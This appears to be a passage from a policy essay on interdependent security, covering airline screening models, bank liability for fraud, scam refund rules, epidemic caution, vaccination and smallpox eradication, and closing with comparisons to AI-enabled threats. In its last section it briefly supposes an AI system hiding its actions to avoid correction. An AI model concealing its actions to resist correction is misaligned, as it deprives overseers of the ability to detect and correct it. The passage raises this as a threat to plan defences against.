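*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem with airlines in mind. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, in Scotland. The bag containing it had come from Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport. An airline that screens every bag at its own check-in desks is still exposed to bombs in bags transferred from other airlines.

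In the simplest version of the model, two identical firms each decide whether to pay c for protection. A firm that does not pay suffers a direct breach with probability p. It also passes on a breach to its neighbour with probability q, which the neighbour's protection cannot prevent. A breach costs L, and a second breach adds no further damage.

If the neighbour invests in protection, it passes no risk on to the firm. The firm then either pays c to protect itself or faces an expected loss of pL, so investing is worthwhile if c < pL.

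If the neighbour does not invest, a firm that protects itself pays c and still expects to lose qL. A firm that does not protect itself expects to lose pL from direct breaches. It also expects to lose qL through the neighbour, but only in the fraction 1 − p of cases in which a direct breach has not already done the damage. Investing therefore pays if

c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL

which simplifies to

c < pL(1 − q)

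The limit is lower because, with probability q, the firm would suffer the loss anyway and would have spent its money for nothing.

Suppose that p = 0.2, q = 0.3, L = 100 and c = 16. The table gives a firm's expected cost in each case:

| | Neighbour invests | Neighbour does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | 16 | 46 |
| Firm does not invest | 20 | 44 |

If a firm's neighbour invests, investing lowers the firm's expected cost from 20 to 16. If the neighbour does not invest, investing raises it from 44 to 46. Both investing and neither investing are therefore stable outcomes. Two firms that are not investing would save 56 in total if both invested, but neither gains by investing alone.

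What would get them out depends on the cost of protection:

| Cost of protection | What firms do separately | What is best for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14 | Both invest | Both invest |
| 14 to 20 | Both invest or neither does | Both invest |
| 20 to 44 | Neither invests | Both invest |
| Above 44 | Neither invests | Neither invests |

If protection costs between 14 and 20, each firm needs only to be confident that the other will invest. Once they have agreed to invest, neither gains by breaking the agreement. If it costs between 20 and 44, both firms are still better off if both invest, but each can gain by breaking the agreement. At a cost of 25, for instance, each firm would be 19 better off if both invested than if neither did, but either could then gain another 5 by dropping its protection while the other kept paying. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement will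 work only if someone can enforce it.

The effect of adding more firms depends on whether the harm can be copied. A bomb can destroy only one aircraft, so each airline is less likely to receive a particular dangerous bag as the number of airlines grows, but a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. If ten firms share a network and the numbers above apply to each pair independently, the probability that at least one of nine unprotected firms passes a breach to the tenth is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96 per cent. The tenth firm then benefits from protecting itself alone only if protection costs less than about 0.8, compared with 14 when there were two firms. Kunreuther and Heal show that this limit falls towards zero as the network grows.

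### Tipping

When both outcomes are stable, getting a few parties to invest may be enough to make investing worthwhile for the rest, which is called tipping. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in a more general version of *Interdependent Security*, give an example in which three airlines each lose 1,000 if a bomb explodes on one of their planes. Screening costs the first two airlines 85 each and the third 200. The third is also the most dangerous to the others, with a 30 per cent chance of passing a bomb to each of them if it doesn't screen, compared with 10 per cent for either of the first two.

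If nobody screens, the first two airlines each expect to lose 433 and the third 352. If only one of the first two screened, it would save 63, less than the 85 that screening costs, so neither does. But if the third airline screens, the saving for each of the others rises to at least 90, and both follow. The three airlines then pay 85, 85 and 200, which is less than each expected to lose when nobody screened. The first two could afford to pay the third to begin. Screening can also spread one airline at a time. If it cost the second airline 95, that airline would not follow the third alone, but it would follow once the first had also started, because its saving would then rise to 100.

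Under the model's assumptions, the smallest group that can tip the rest into protecting themselves consists of the parties whose neglect harms others most. Paying this group to change is also the cheapest way to get everyone to change, so a government or trade association could concentrate on a few large firms. Tipping is easier still if attackers avoid protected targets, because the remaining unprotected firms then face more attacks.

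But Heal and Kunreuther also prove that this kind of tipping requires losses that do not add up. If a second breach costs as much as the first, losses do add up, and a firm's own protection is worth pL whatever its neighbour does. Most fraud is like this, since a bank that loses £1,000 to one criminal can lose another £1,000 to the next. If losses add up in the two-firm example, each firm would pay up to 20 for protection worth 50 to the pair. Seeing others invest would not raise the amount a firm was willing to pay, but making it pay for the harm it passed on would.

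### Ways to make a party pay for harm to others

Liability does this directly by making an unprotected firm compensate its neighbour for any breach it passes on. Investing then pays whenever c is below (p + q)L, or 50 in the original example, if the neighbour is protected, and below 44 if the neighbour is unprotected. Liability therefore removes both the bad equilibrium and the temptation to break an agreement.

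Proving who caused the loss is difficult. After Lockerbie, forensic experts needed many months to establish which bag had held the bomb and where it came from. Courts may also limit how far liability extends. Kunreuther and Heal cite a New York case in which the court stated that a person who negligently starts a fire is liable to the owner of the building where it begins, but not to the owners of other buildings it spreads to.

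Insurance can reward protection through lower premiums, but an insurer normally pays for its own client's losses, whoever caused them. In the example, protection costs a firm 16, but an insurer covering only that firm could offer a discount of only 14 for investing while its neighbour remained unprotected. A single insurer covering both firms could require both to invest. Its expected claims would then fall from 88 to nothing, so it could cut premiums by more than the firms spent on protection. Insurance can also make clients careless, which insurers limit by leaving part of each loss with the client or by inspecting the client's precautions.

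Purchasing requirements and reputation rely on the threat of lost business. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't. Similarly, a hospital could refuse to connect to a supplier without adequate defences, and researchers could buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. Reputation works if customers can tell careful firms from careless ones and are willing to switch.

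These measures depend on the state to different degrees. Liability needs a court, and usually a statute or precedent that defines who owes what. Insurers and buyers need courts mainly to enforce their contracts, but only a legislature can make insurance or a purchasing condition compulsory for everyone. Reputation needs no legal force if firms publish their records willingly, though firms with poor records have little reason to. Even liability does not require a central plan of defence, because a legislature can decide who pays for a loss and leave that party to work out how to prevent it.

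### Cash machines in two countries

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a cash machine withdrawal. In the United States, a judge had found that a customer's word outweighed that of the bank's experts, and the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault and told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

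The British approach gave the banks little reason to look for faults. Staff could steal from accounts with little risk of detection, and because the banks kept no central records of complaints, they could not track patterns of fraud. In June 1992 the minister responsible for bank regulation claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals and other transactions made each day. That figure later rose to one in 34,000 under pressure from a lawsuit, and Anderson guessed that the true rate was about one in 10,000.

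British bankers predicted an avalanche of false claims if they had to pay whenever a customer complained. In the United States, false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* found that British banks bought more security hardware than American ones, and concluded that the hardware's real function was to help them win disputes. Anderson's later *Why Information Security is Hard* reported that American banks had spent less on security, but more effectively, and had suffered much less fraud. In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls Varian, whose model of reliability appears above, suggesting that British banks had become careless because the law shielded them from the losses.

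The comparison supports the view that losses should fall on whoever can prevent them, but the two countries' banking systems differed in other ways, and Anderson gives no comparable fraud rates for them. As an expert adviser to customers suing British banks, Anderson had access to unusual evidence but also a stake in the argument.

### Britain's rule on transfers made under deception

A disputed withdrawal is one that the customer denies making. In an authorised push payment scam, the customer makes the payment because a criminal has deceived them, perhaps by posing as a bank employee or a relative. The customer's bank could try to stop the transfer. The bank that holds the criminal's account could also notice something wrong, but it used to lose nothing if it didn't.

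Britain tried a voluntary solution first. By 2022, banks that had signed a code on refunds handled about 90 per cent of the relevant payments. In 2023 these banks refunded 68 per cent of the money their customers lost, while most of the others refunded only 17 per cent. The code achieved a lot for a voluntary scheme, but it didn't protect customers of banks that hadn't joined. Banks that received stolen money also generally paid nothing towards refunds.

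In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), a public body, made refunds compulsory. The sending bank must normally repay the victim within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving bank bears half the cost. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, or refuse to pay if the customer was not careful enough, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

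Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, examined the first year. The value of scams was about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The PSR (2026) reports a higher share, 88 per cent for the 18 months to March 2026, because it excludes claims that do not qualify under the rule.

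The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group and could not isolate its effect statistically. Still, the pattern of the fall suggests that liability mattered. The five banks and payment firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their total payments reduced that rate by 52 to 94 per cent. The five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by at most 23 per cent, and some did not reduce theirs at all. One firm that had not signed the old code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, which included machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money.

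The regulator did not prescribe these measures. Some firms built their own monitoring systems, 12 of 23 bought tools from outside companies, and others hired specialists to talk to customers who were under a criminal's influence. This is emergent defence in a fairly strong sense, although it depended on a central decision about who should bear the loss. Liability did less to get banks to share data with each other. Sharing is of little use until most banks take part, small banks doubt that it is worth the expense, and efforts to make it compulsory have stalled.

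The rule's overall benefit is less certain than the fall in fraud. Frontier Economics estimates that prevention and administration cost the industry £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. Costs and refund rates varied between firms. One firm's annual refund costs rose by the equivalent of 2.6 per cent of its revenue. Among the firms studied, the share of losses refunded ranged from 21 to 94 per cent, though differences in record-keeping explain part of this.

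More recent figures give reason to doubt that the early improvement has lasted. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, the number of authorised payment scams rose by 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, and losses exceeded £316 million (as reported in Chinese by Sputnik, 2026, a Russian state news agency, citing the Financial Times). These figures do not contradict the evaluation, because UK Finance counts cases when banks close them and includes some that the rule does not cover.

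Reputation had much less effect than liability. From October 2023 the PSR published figures on how the 14 largest banking groups dealt with scams. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, and a few smaller firms may have felt some pressure, but Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that banks with poor results lost customers. Few people choose a bank by its refund rate, so a poor ranking does a bank little financial harm.

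### Sharing the loss with telecoms firms

Banks see a scam only near its end. About 30 per cent of British fraud by value begins on online platforms, and another 31 per cent with calls and texts. A platform may earn money from a fraudulent advertisement, while a bank later refunds the victim.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, extends liability to telecoms firms and gives both them and banks specific duties against phishing. Banks must, for example, send customers immediate alerts and impose a 12-hour delay on risky activities after someone sets up a new digital security token. Telecoms firms must block text messages that carry a sender's name but arrive through unauthorised channels, and filter out messages with known malicious links. If the bank has neglected a duty, it pays the victim's loss. If the bank has complied but the telecoms firm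 has not, the telecoms firm pays. If both have complied, the customer bears the loss.

The Singaporean framework covers more of the chain but gives victims less protection. It applies when criminals obtain a customer's login details and take the money themselves, but not when the victim authorised the payment, which is the case the British rule covers. It also gives a bank little financial reason to go beyond its listed duties, so the authorities have to update the list as criminals change their methods. The British rule leaves banks to keep up with new methods, since they pay for most successful scams however the criminals carried them out, but it gives telecoms firms no reason to help.

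Neither scheme makes social media companies pay. Australia passed a law in February 2025 that allows the government to require digital platforms, as well as banks and telecoms firms, to act against scams. In Britain, the PSR has called on technology and telecoms firms to do more and plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms criminals use. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation in December on the refund rule.

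### How much fraud uses AI

The FBI published its first figures on AI-related fraud in April 2026. It received 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These losses were about 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion reported for all cyber-enabled crime. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Criminals used cloned voices, false profiles and identity documents, and videos that imitated public figures or the victims' relatives.

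The FBI warned that its figures might be too low. They are based on complaints that mention AI, and someone deceived by a cloned voice may never learn that it was artificial. Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) reported in November that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had found that scams involving AI rose by almost 400 per cent in a year. The percentage doesn't show how many scams there were, and part of the rise may be due to victims and officials becoming more alert to AI.

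A bank that has to refund victims does not need to know whether a criminal used AI, which is an advantage when the evidence is this poor. But the British results provide little evidence about investment scams, which seem to be the most costly kind of AI-enabled fraud. Victims may take 18 months on average to report these scams, and the evaluation measured the fall in losses only from scams that victims reported within six months.

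### Objections to liability

One objection is that refunds create moral hazard, because people may take less care if someone else will pay, or invent losses to claim a refund. So far there is little sign of this in Britain. Banks rejected about 3 per cent of claims because the customer had been careless, and claims rejected as fraudulent made up 0.5 per cent of the total value. Some banks suspect more dishonesty than they can prove, and they find the standard of care hard to apply. But only 24 per cent of consumers knew of the rule in January 2025, and people are unlikely to become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, so carelessness could increase as more of them learn about it. The American experience with cash machines is more reassuring, because the refund rules there had been in force for years.

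Criminals can also switch to payments the rule does not cover. Losses from international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule's net benefit would shrink to between −£4 million and £8 million a year if the rule caused all of this increase and if scams that victims had not yet reported fell as much as the others. It still thinks the benefit is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule, partly through AI. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the regulator settled the rule. Extending liability to more kinds of payment would reduce this problem, though a regulator can't easily bind a foreign bank or exchange.

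Many attackers are beyond the reach of the courts. Liability can still work if it falls on a company whose services the attackers need. A British bank, for example, must refund a fraud victim even if the criminal is abroad or is never identified. This approach fails when attackers don't depend on such a company, or when the company is also out of reach. Someone who has downloaded an AI model and runs it on their own computer no longer needs the supplier, and a DNA manufacturer abroad may ignore another country's courts.

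The most serious objection to liability is that some losses are larger than any defendant can pay. Suppose a company worth £10 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £10 billion of damage. Preventing this would be worth £10 million a year to society. The company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected payment is only £10,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Fraud rarely raises this problem, because individual losses are small compared with a bank's resources, and more than 99 per cent of claims eligible under the British rule are below the £85,000 limit. But a small laboratory or software company could cause much more harm than it could pay for.

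Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer has more money than the company and a reason to inspect its precautions. American law requires operators of nuclear power plants to buy insurance and to share the cost of a large accident, up to a limit. This makes more money available to victims, but the operators do not bear losses above the limit, and an insurer can also run out of money. Where the possible damage exceeds what a whole industry could pay, a legislature has to require protection in advance, though private inspectors and insurers can help enforce the requirement, as Kunreuther and Heal suggest.

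## How people respond to danger on their own: evidence from public health

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm to others. In an epidemic, people already have a reason to be careful, because they may fall ill if they meet others. Many avoid crowds before any authority tells them to, which also protects the people they would have met. Public health records of how people respond to danger are also far better than any yet collected on AI-enabled threats.

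### Caution that follows the danger

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people a typical case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If R0 is 3, one case leads to three more, then nine, then 27. An epidemic grows while each case infects more than one other person, and shrinks when each infects fewer than one.

Suppose that people follow the number of daily deaths, D, and reduce their contacts to a fraction 1/(1 + kD) of the normal level. The constant k measures how strongly they react. If k is 0.1, for example, ten deaths a day are enough to halve contacts. Each case then infects R0/(1 + kD) others. The epidemic stops growing or shrinking when this number is exactly 1, which means that 1 + kD = R0, or

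D = (R0 − 1)/k

With R0 = 3 and k = 0.1, the epidemic settles at 20 deaths a day:

| Deaths a day | Contacts, compared with normal | People each case infects | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3 | Rapid growth |
| 10 | 50% | 1.5 | Growth |
| 20 | 33% | 1 | No change |
| 40 | 20% | 0.6 | Decline |

The epidemic settles at 20 deaths a day without anyone choosing that level. When deaths are higher, people are careful enough to make the epidemic shrink, but they relax as it shrinks, and the decline stops. Caution that fades with the danger therefore contains a threat without ending it. If people reacted twice as strongly, with k = 0.2, the epidemic would settle at ten deaths a day, and no value of k would bring it to zero. Contacts settle at a third of the normal level in every case, so in the long run a more fearful population stays at home just as much as a less fearful one,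 but in response to fewer deaths.

This kind of caution mainly delays infections. Imagine a country of 10 million people and a disease that kills 1 per cent of those it infects. If nobody took precautions, the disease would infect about 94 per cent of the population within months and kill about 94,000 people. With the level of caution shown in the table, it would kill about 7,300 in the first year. But at that rate, it would take more than nine years for enough people to become immune for the epidemic to die out by itself. The delay is most useful if someone develops a vaccine in that time.

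Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) studied a more detailed model of this kind in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*. In the simplest case, their formula for the plateau reduces to the one above. They wanted to explain why daily Covid-19 deaths in many American states had fallen much more slowly than they rose. In their model, deaths level off while most people are still susceptible, so the danger is not necessarily over once deaths have peaked.

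Delays make matters worse because deaths reflect infections from weeks earlier, so people relax when deaths are low even if infections are rising again. When Weitz and colleagues modelled hospital stays of 7 to 28 days before death, longer stays produced larger waves. In their model, people who responded to the total number of deaths so far, which can only rise, brought the epidemic down quickly. A society can therefore do better by remembering past harm than by reacting only to the latest news.

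The data did not fully fit the simple model. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths in 17 states with Google's records of how much people moved around. In most of these states, people began to move more before deaths peaked, whereas the model implied they would wait. Weitz and colleagues suggest that people grew tired of staying at home, but that lasting habits such as wearing masks made each contact less risky. They offer this as a proof of concept, and other explanations are possible.

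*Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) builds fatigue into a model of a disease that never disappears. In the long run, caution reduces the share of people infected at any one time from 5.8 to 1.6 per cent, but it also makes waves of infection last longer. In the simulations of *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks* (2023), caution lowered the peak whether people reacted to national figures or to infections among their own contacts, but it reduced total infections much more when they reacted to their own contacts. *Epidemic paradox induced by awareness driven network dynamics* (2024), however, describes simulated networks in which greater awareness led to larger epidemics.

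### American shoppers in the spring of 2020

Models cannot show how much of the caution in a real epidemic is voluntary. In spring 2020, fear of Covid-19 and stay-at-home orders spread across the United States at about the same time, so a simple comparison of behaviour before and after an order wrongly attributes the effects of fear to the order.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, separated the effect of stay-at-home orders from that of people's own caution by studying areas where people commute across a boundary between jurisdictions. In the Quad Cities, for instance, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf, in Iowa, were not. Elsewhere, one side of a boundary imposed its order earlier than the other. Residents of both sides presumably heard much the same news and faced a similar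 risk of infection, so a difference in their behaviour in the same week probably reflects the order.

The data came from about 45 million mobile phones and covered customer visits to 2.25 million businesses. Between the start of March and the week of 12 April, visits fell by 60 per cent. In the comparison across boundaries, the orders accounted for only about 7 percentage points of this fall, although in a simple before-and-after comparison they appeared to account for nearly all of it. Before an order began, visits had fallen almost identically in the counties it covered and in neighbouring counties that did not impose one that week. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only 6.8 per cent.

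Other patterns also suggest that people were responding to the risk of infection. Visits fell more in counties with more deaths, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. Based on how visits varied with deaths in neighbouring counties, the rise in deaths could account for about half of the total fall in visits.

These results are good evidence that millions of people changed their behaviour quickly without an order, but they do not show how much government mattered overall. The comparison removes anything that affected both sides of a boundary equally, such as a presidential speech, a national travel ban or the cancellation of a sports season. If the order in Illinois also alarmed people in Iowa, the study counts their reaction as voluntary. The phone data also measure visits, not infections, and leave out factories and other workplaces without customers.

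Other studies from the same months, cited in the June 2020 draft of Goolsbee and Syverson's paper, had mixed results. Gupta and colleagues attributed 60 per cent of the fall in American employment to state distancing policies, but could not rule out that the fall had begun earlier. Aum and colleagues found that employment in South Korea fell sharply in areas with large outbreaks, even though the government had not imposed a large-scale lockdown.

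An entirely voluntary response may still be too small, because someone deciding whether to go to a restaurant considers their own risk but not the risk to people they might infect afterwards. Syverson said the results do not imply that lockdowns are ineffective, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Caution also costs some people much more than others. An office worker with a laptop could stay at home without losing pay, while a bus driver or care worker usually could not.

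The decentralized public response in 2020 also relied on information that came largely from public bodies. In March, few people in a county knew anyone who had died of Covid-19, so they learned of the danger from hospitals, laboratories and health departments through the news. Weitz and colleagues warn that authorities may miss many deaths during an intense outbreak, which would make people less careful when the danger is greatest. In the simple model, if officials report only half of all deaths, people behave as if k were half as large, and the true number of deaths settles at 40 a day instead of 20.

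### Why voluntary vaccination stops short

Staying at home during an outbreak reduces an immediate danger. But vaccination works best before an outbreak, when people have less to fear and so less personal reason to get vaccinated.

If a fraction v of the population is immune, each case infects R0(1 − v) others. An outbreak dies out if this is below 1, which is true when

v > 1 − 1/R0

For R0 = 3, the herd immunity threshold is 67 per cent. Estimates of R0 for measles usually range from 12 to 18, and even at 12 the threshold is 91.7 per cent. Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97 per cent of recipients, so about 94.5 per cent of the population has to be vaccinated to reach that threshold. Above it, the vaccinated also protect babies and people with weak immune systems who cannot have the vaccine.

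Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, showed why parents who consider only their own child will not vaccinate enough children to reach the herd immunity threshold. If nearly everyone else is immune, an unvaccinated child is very unlikely to catch the disease, so even a tiny risk from the vaccine can seem larger than the risk of going without.

A simple example shows how far short of the threshold parents stop. In a stable population with a perfect vaccine, an unvaccinated person's chance of eventually catching the disease is 1 − 1/(R0(1 − v)), where v is the share vaccinated. With R0 = 12, this chance is 83 per cent when half the population is vaccinated, 17 per cent when nine tenths are, and zero at the threshold. Parents who think the vaccine is half as bad as measles will vaccinate only while the chance of infection is above 50 per cent, so coverage settles at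 83.3 per cent. If they think it is a hundredth as bad, coverage settles at 91.6 per cent.

The second figure is less than a tenth of a percentage point below the threshold. Measles would keep circulating, but only one unvaccinated person in a hundred would ever catch it. Free riding by well-informed parents therefore makes measles hard to eliminate but does not by itself cause large epidemics. Those happen only when many parents think the vaccine is much more dangerous than it is, or have trouble getting it. Bauch and Earn also found that coverage is hard to restore after a vaccine scare, even once people fear the vaccine much less.

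Recent events in the Americas fit this analysis only in part. In the United States, measles vaccination among children starting school fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). Because the vaccine is 97 per cent effective, about 90 per cent of an average class is immune, slightly below the threshold. The country had 2,289 cases in 2025 and 6,943 by 3 December 2026, the most in any year since 1991, according to *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Twelve people had died in 2026, compared with three in 2025. About 97 per cent of the cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown.

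In November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the regional office of the World Health Organization, withdrew the measles elimination status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. The same strain had circulated in each country for at least 12 months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). Canada had lost its status a year earlier. 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) quotes PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, who warned that continuous transmission anywhere makes the virus more likely to reach unvaccinated people elsewhere. But Barbosa reported that Canada had since stopped the outbreak that led to its loss of status, so the setback is reversible.

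Free riding is probably only a small part of the explanation. American states generally require vaccination for school, with exemptions, so the system was never wholly voluntary. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review of research, found evidence of free riding but also of the influence of trust, social norms, mandates and misinformation. A national average is also a poor measure of local risk. Measles can still spread in a town with 80 per cent coverage, even if another town's 99 per cent raises the average. PAHO therefore recommends at least 95 per cent coverage in every community.

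The outbreak also led to a dispute over the number of deaths, which people need to know to decide how cautious to be. In mid-November the states had reported ten deaths, while the website of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) listed six. Contagion Live reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, had asked the CDC's director not to count deaths reported by states, citing a lack of evidence that measles was involved. The CDC is now working with state epidemiologists on a common definition of a measles death. Until they agree on one, parents who compare the risks of measles and the vaccine will find conflicting figures for measles deaths.

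The conflict between private and public interest can be sharper when the danger is a deliberate attack. Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003), in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, considered whether Americans should be able to choose vaccination against smallpox in case terrorists released the virus. The vaccine has serious side effects in rare cases and an attack may never come, so it can make sense for each person to wait, even if the population would be safer with more people vaccinated in advance.

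### How countries eradicated smallpox

*Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* (Perisic and Bauch, 2009) contrasts the theory that self-interest makes eradication difficult or impossible with the history of smallpox. Smallpox still infected an estimated 10 million to 15 million people a year in more than 30 countries in 1967, when WHO began an intensified campaign against it. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

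WHO coordinated what every country needed. It set a standard for freeze-dried vaccine, which survives tropical heat, and had laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands test batches. It promoted a simple forked needle that used about a quarter as much vaccine as older methods and that people could learn to use in minutes. It also collected weekly case reports, distributed money and donated vaccine, and checked countries' claims to be free of smallpox. But it could not give orders to governments, which ran their own programmes.

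Local teams worked out much of the method used to eradicate smallpox. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country. In eastern Nigeria in December 1966, the American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine for this, so his team asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then vaccinated the people around each one. They stopped the outbreak within about six months, although well under 80 per cent of the region's people were immune. The method can work with fewer people immune because the virus can spread only through a patient's contacts, who are the people vaccinated.

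WHO then encouraged other countries to use this approach, and their teams adapted it. In India, searchers went from house to house with a picture of a child with smallpox and offered rewards to people who reported cases. Some teams in India and Bangladesh also vaccinated people by force, sometimes after breaking into their homes. The campaign depended on voluntary cooperation between states, but this coercion makes it a weaker example of voluntary cooperation at the local level.

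Eradication is a weakest-link problem, so the last countries with smallpox mattered to all the others. As long as the disease survived anywhere, other countries had to keep vaccinating or accept the risk of an outbreak. In 1972 a pilgrim brought smallpox back to Yugoslavia from Iraq, more than 40 years after Yugoslavia's last case. The outbreak infected 175 people and killed 35, and the government vaccinated about 18 million.

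Wealthy countries therefore had a selfish reason to help the poorest. The United States alone spent about $150 million on smallpox vaccination and quarantine in 1968, while the whole intensified campaign cost roughly $300 million over more than a decade. Paying for eradication abroad was cheaper than continuing to guard against smallpox at home, as when someone in the weakest-link model pays to strengthen a neighbour's dike instead of preparing for floods.

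Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal hosts, its rash was easy to see, and vaccination could protect people even a few days after exposure. Countries have worked together against polio since 1988 and have still not eradicated it, partly because most infected people have no symptoms but can still spread the virus.

### Early warning

Both private caution and vaccination around known cases depend on someone noticing an outbreak early. Scientists founded one of the best-known warning systems, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases (ProMED), as an email list in 1994. Doctors, journalists and other readers send in reports of unusual illness, and specialist moderators check and publish them. In February 2003, ProMED published a query about deaths in Guangzhou, a day before Chinese officials announced an outbreak of the disease later named SARS. On 30 December 2019,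 it asked for information about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, after an official notice had leaked.

The ProMED email list needs no government's permission to publish, so it can report what a government would prefer to hide. Its weakness is funding, because everyone benefits from its warnings whether they pay or not. In 2023 some moderators stopped work over late payment and plans to charge subscribers. ProMED also cannot force a country to investigate a report or to give foreign scientists access to samples.

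The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, fill part of this gap. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. Since the 2005 revision, WHO may also act on unofficial reports, including those from ProMED, and ask governments to verify them, so the informal network and the formal rules make each other more useful.

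But WHO cannot punish a government that fails to report an outbreak, and a country that does report one may lose trade and tourism while the benefits go mostly to others. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and many countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. Countries that want early warnings would do better to compensate the countries that provide them.

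In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It is not yet in force because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 must then ratify it. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) set out the intended exchange. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

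Negotiators plan to present the annex to the World Health Assembly in May 2027. In September 2026 they had still not agreed on what countries must do when they detect a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, or which pathogens the system should cover (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*).

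If it comes into force, the agreement is meant to change governments' incentives, much as the British rule on refunds changed those of banks. It would not create a central command, because it expressly gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. The United States left WHO in January 2026, so one of the countries with the most scientific capacity to contribute may stay outside the agreement.

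### Where the comparison with AI holds

Scams are probably the AI-enabled threat most like an epidemic in which people take precautions voluntarily. When criminals begin to use a new trick, such as cloning a relative's voice, victims tell their friends and the press reports it. People become more suspicious, and criminals earn less from the trick. Then people's attention moves on, and the trick works on some of them again. If this pattern holds, fraud will tend to settle at some level rather than disappear, and better public statistics on scams would lower that level by letting people react sooner.

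Unlike a virus, however, a criminal can study defences and deliberately work around them, for instance by switching to payments that the British refund rule does not cover. AI systems may be able to adapt faster than people, because they can try many approaches and compare the results. If attackers make everyone's precautions half as effective, that is equivalent to halving k, and the harm settles at twice its previous level. When attackers can adapt like this, publishing a detailed warning can help them as well as defenders.

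People also need to see signs of danger before they take precautions on their own. Covid-19 caused visible illness and deaths within weeks, but someone who steals files or plants hidden access in a network may leave no sign for months. A capable AI system trying to avoid correction would have a reason to hide its actions until it was too late to stop it. Defence against such threats has to begin before people see the evidence that normally persuades them to act, because if the first visible harm is also the worst, waiting for it will leave them no safer than doing nothing.

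Eradication is also harder to imitate with AI. A disease disappears when its last chain of infection ends, but anyone who has a copy of an AI model can make another. Even smallpox could return if someone rebuilt the virus. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt its relative, the horsepox virus, from DNA ordered by post, which is one reason to screen such orders.

Software fixes can spread faster than vaccines, because a company can write a fix once and send it to millions of machines within days. After the first Covid-19 vaccinations outside trials in December 2020, it took nearly a year for half of the world's people to receive a dose, because factories had to make each dose and someone had to inject it.

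But repairing a computer protects others less than vaccinating a person does. Measles can reach an unvaccinated child only through other people, so enough immunity around the child stops it. A self-copying computer worm spreads in a similar way, and repairs can stop it too. But a criminal who searches the internet for vulnerable machines can attack each one directly, so a village clinic that hasn't repaired its computers is as exposed as before, even if 95 per cent of owners have repaired theirs.

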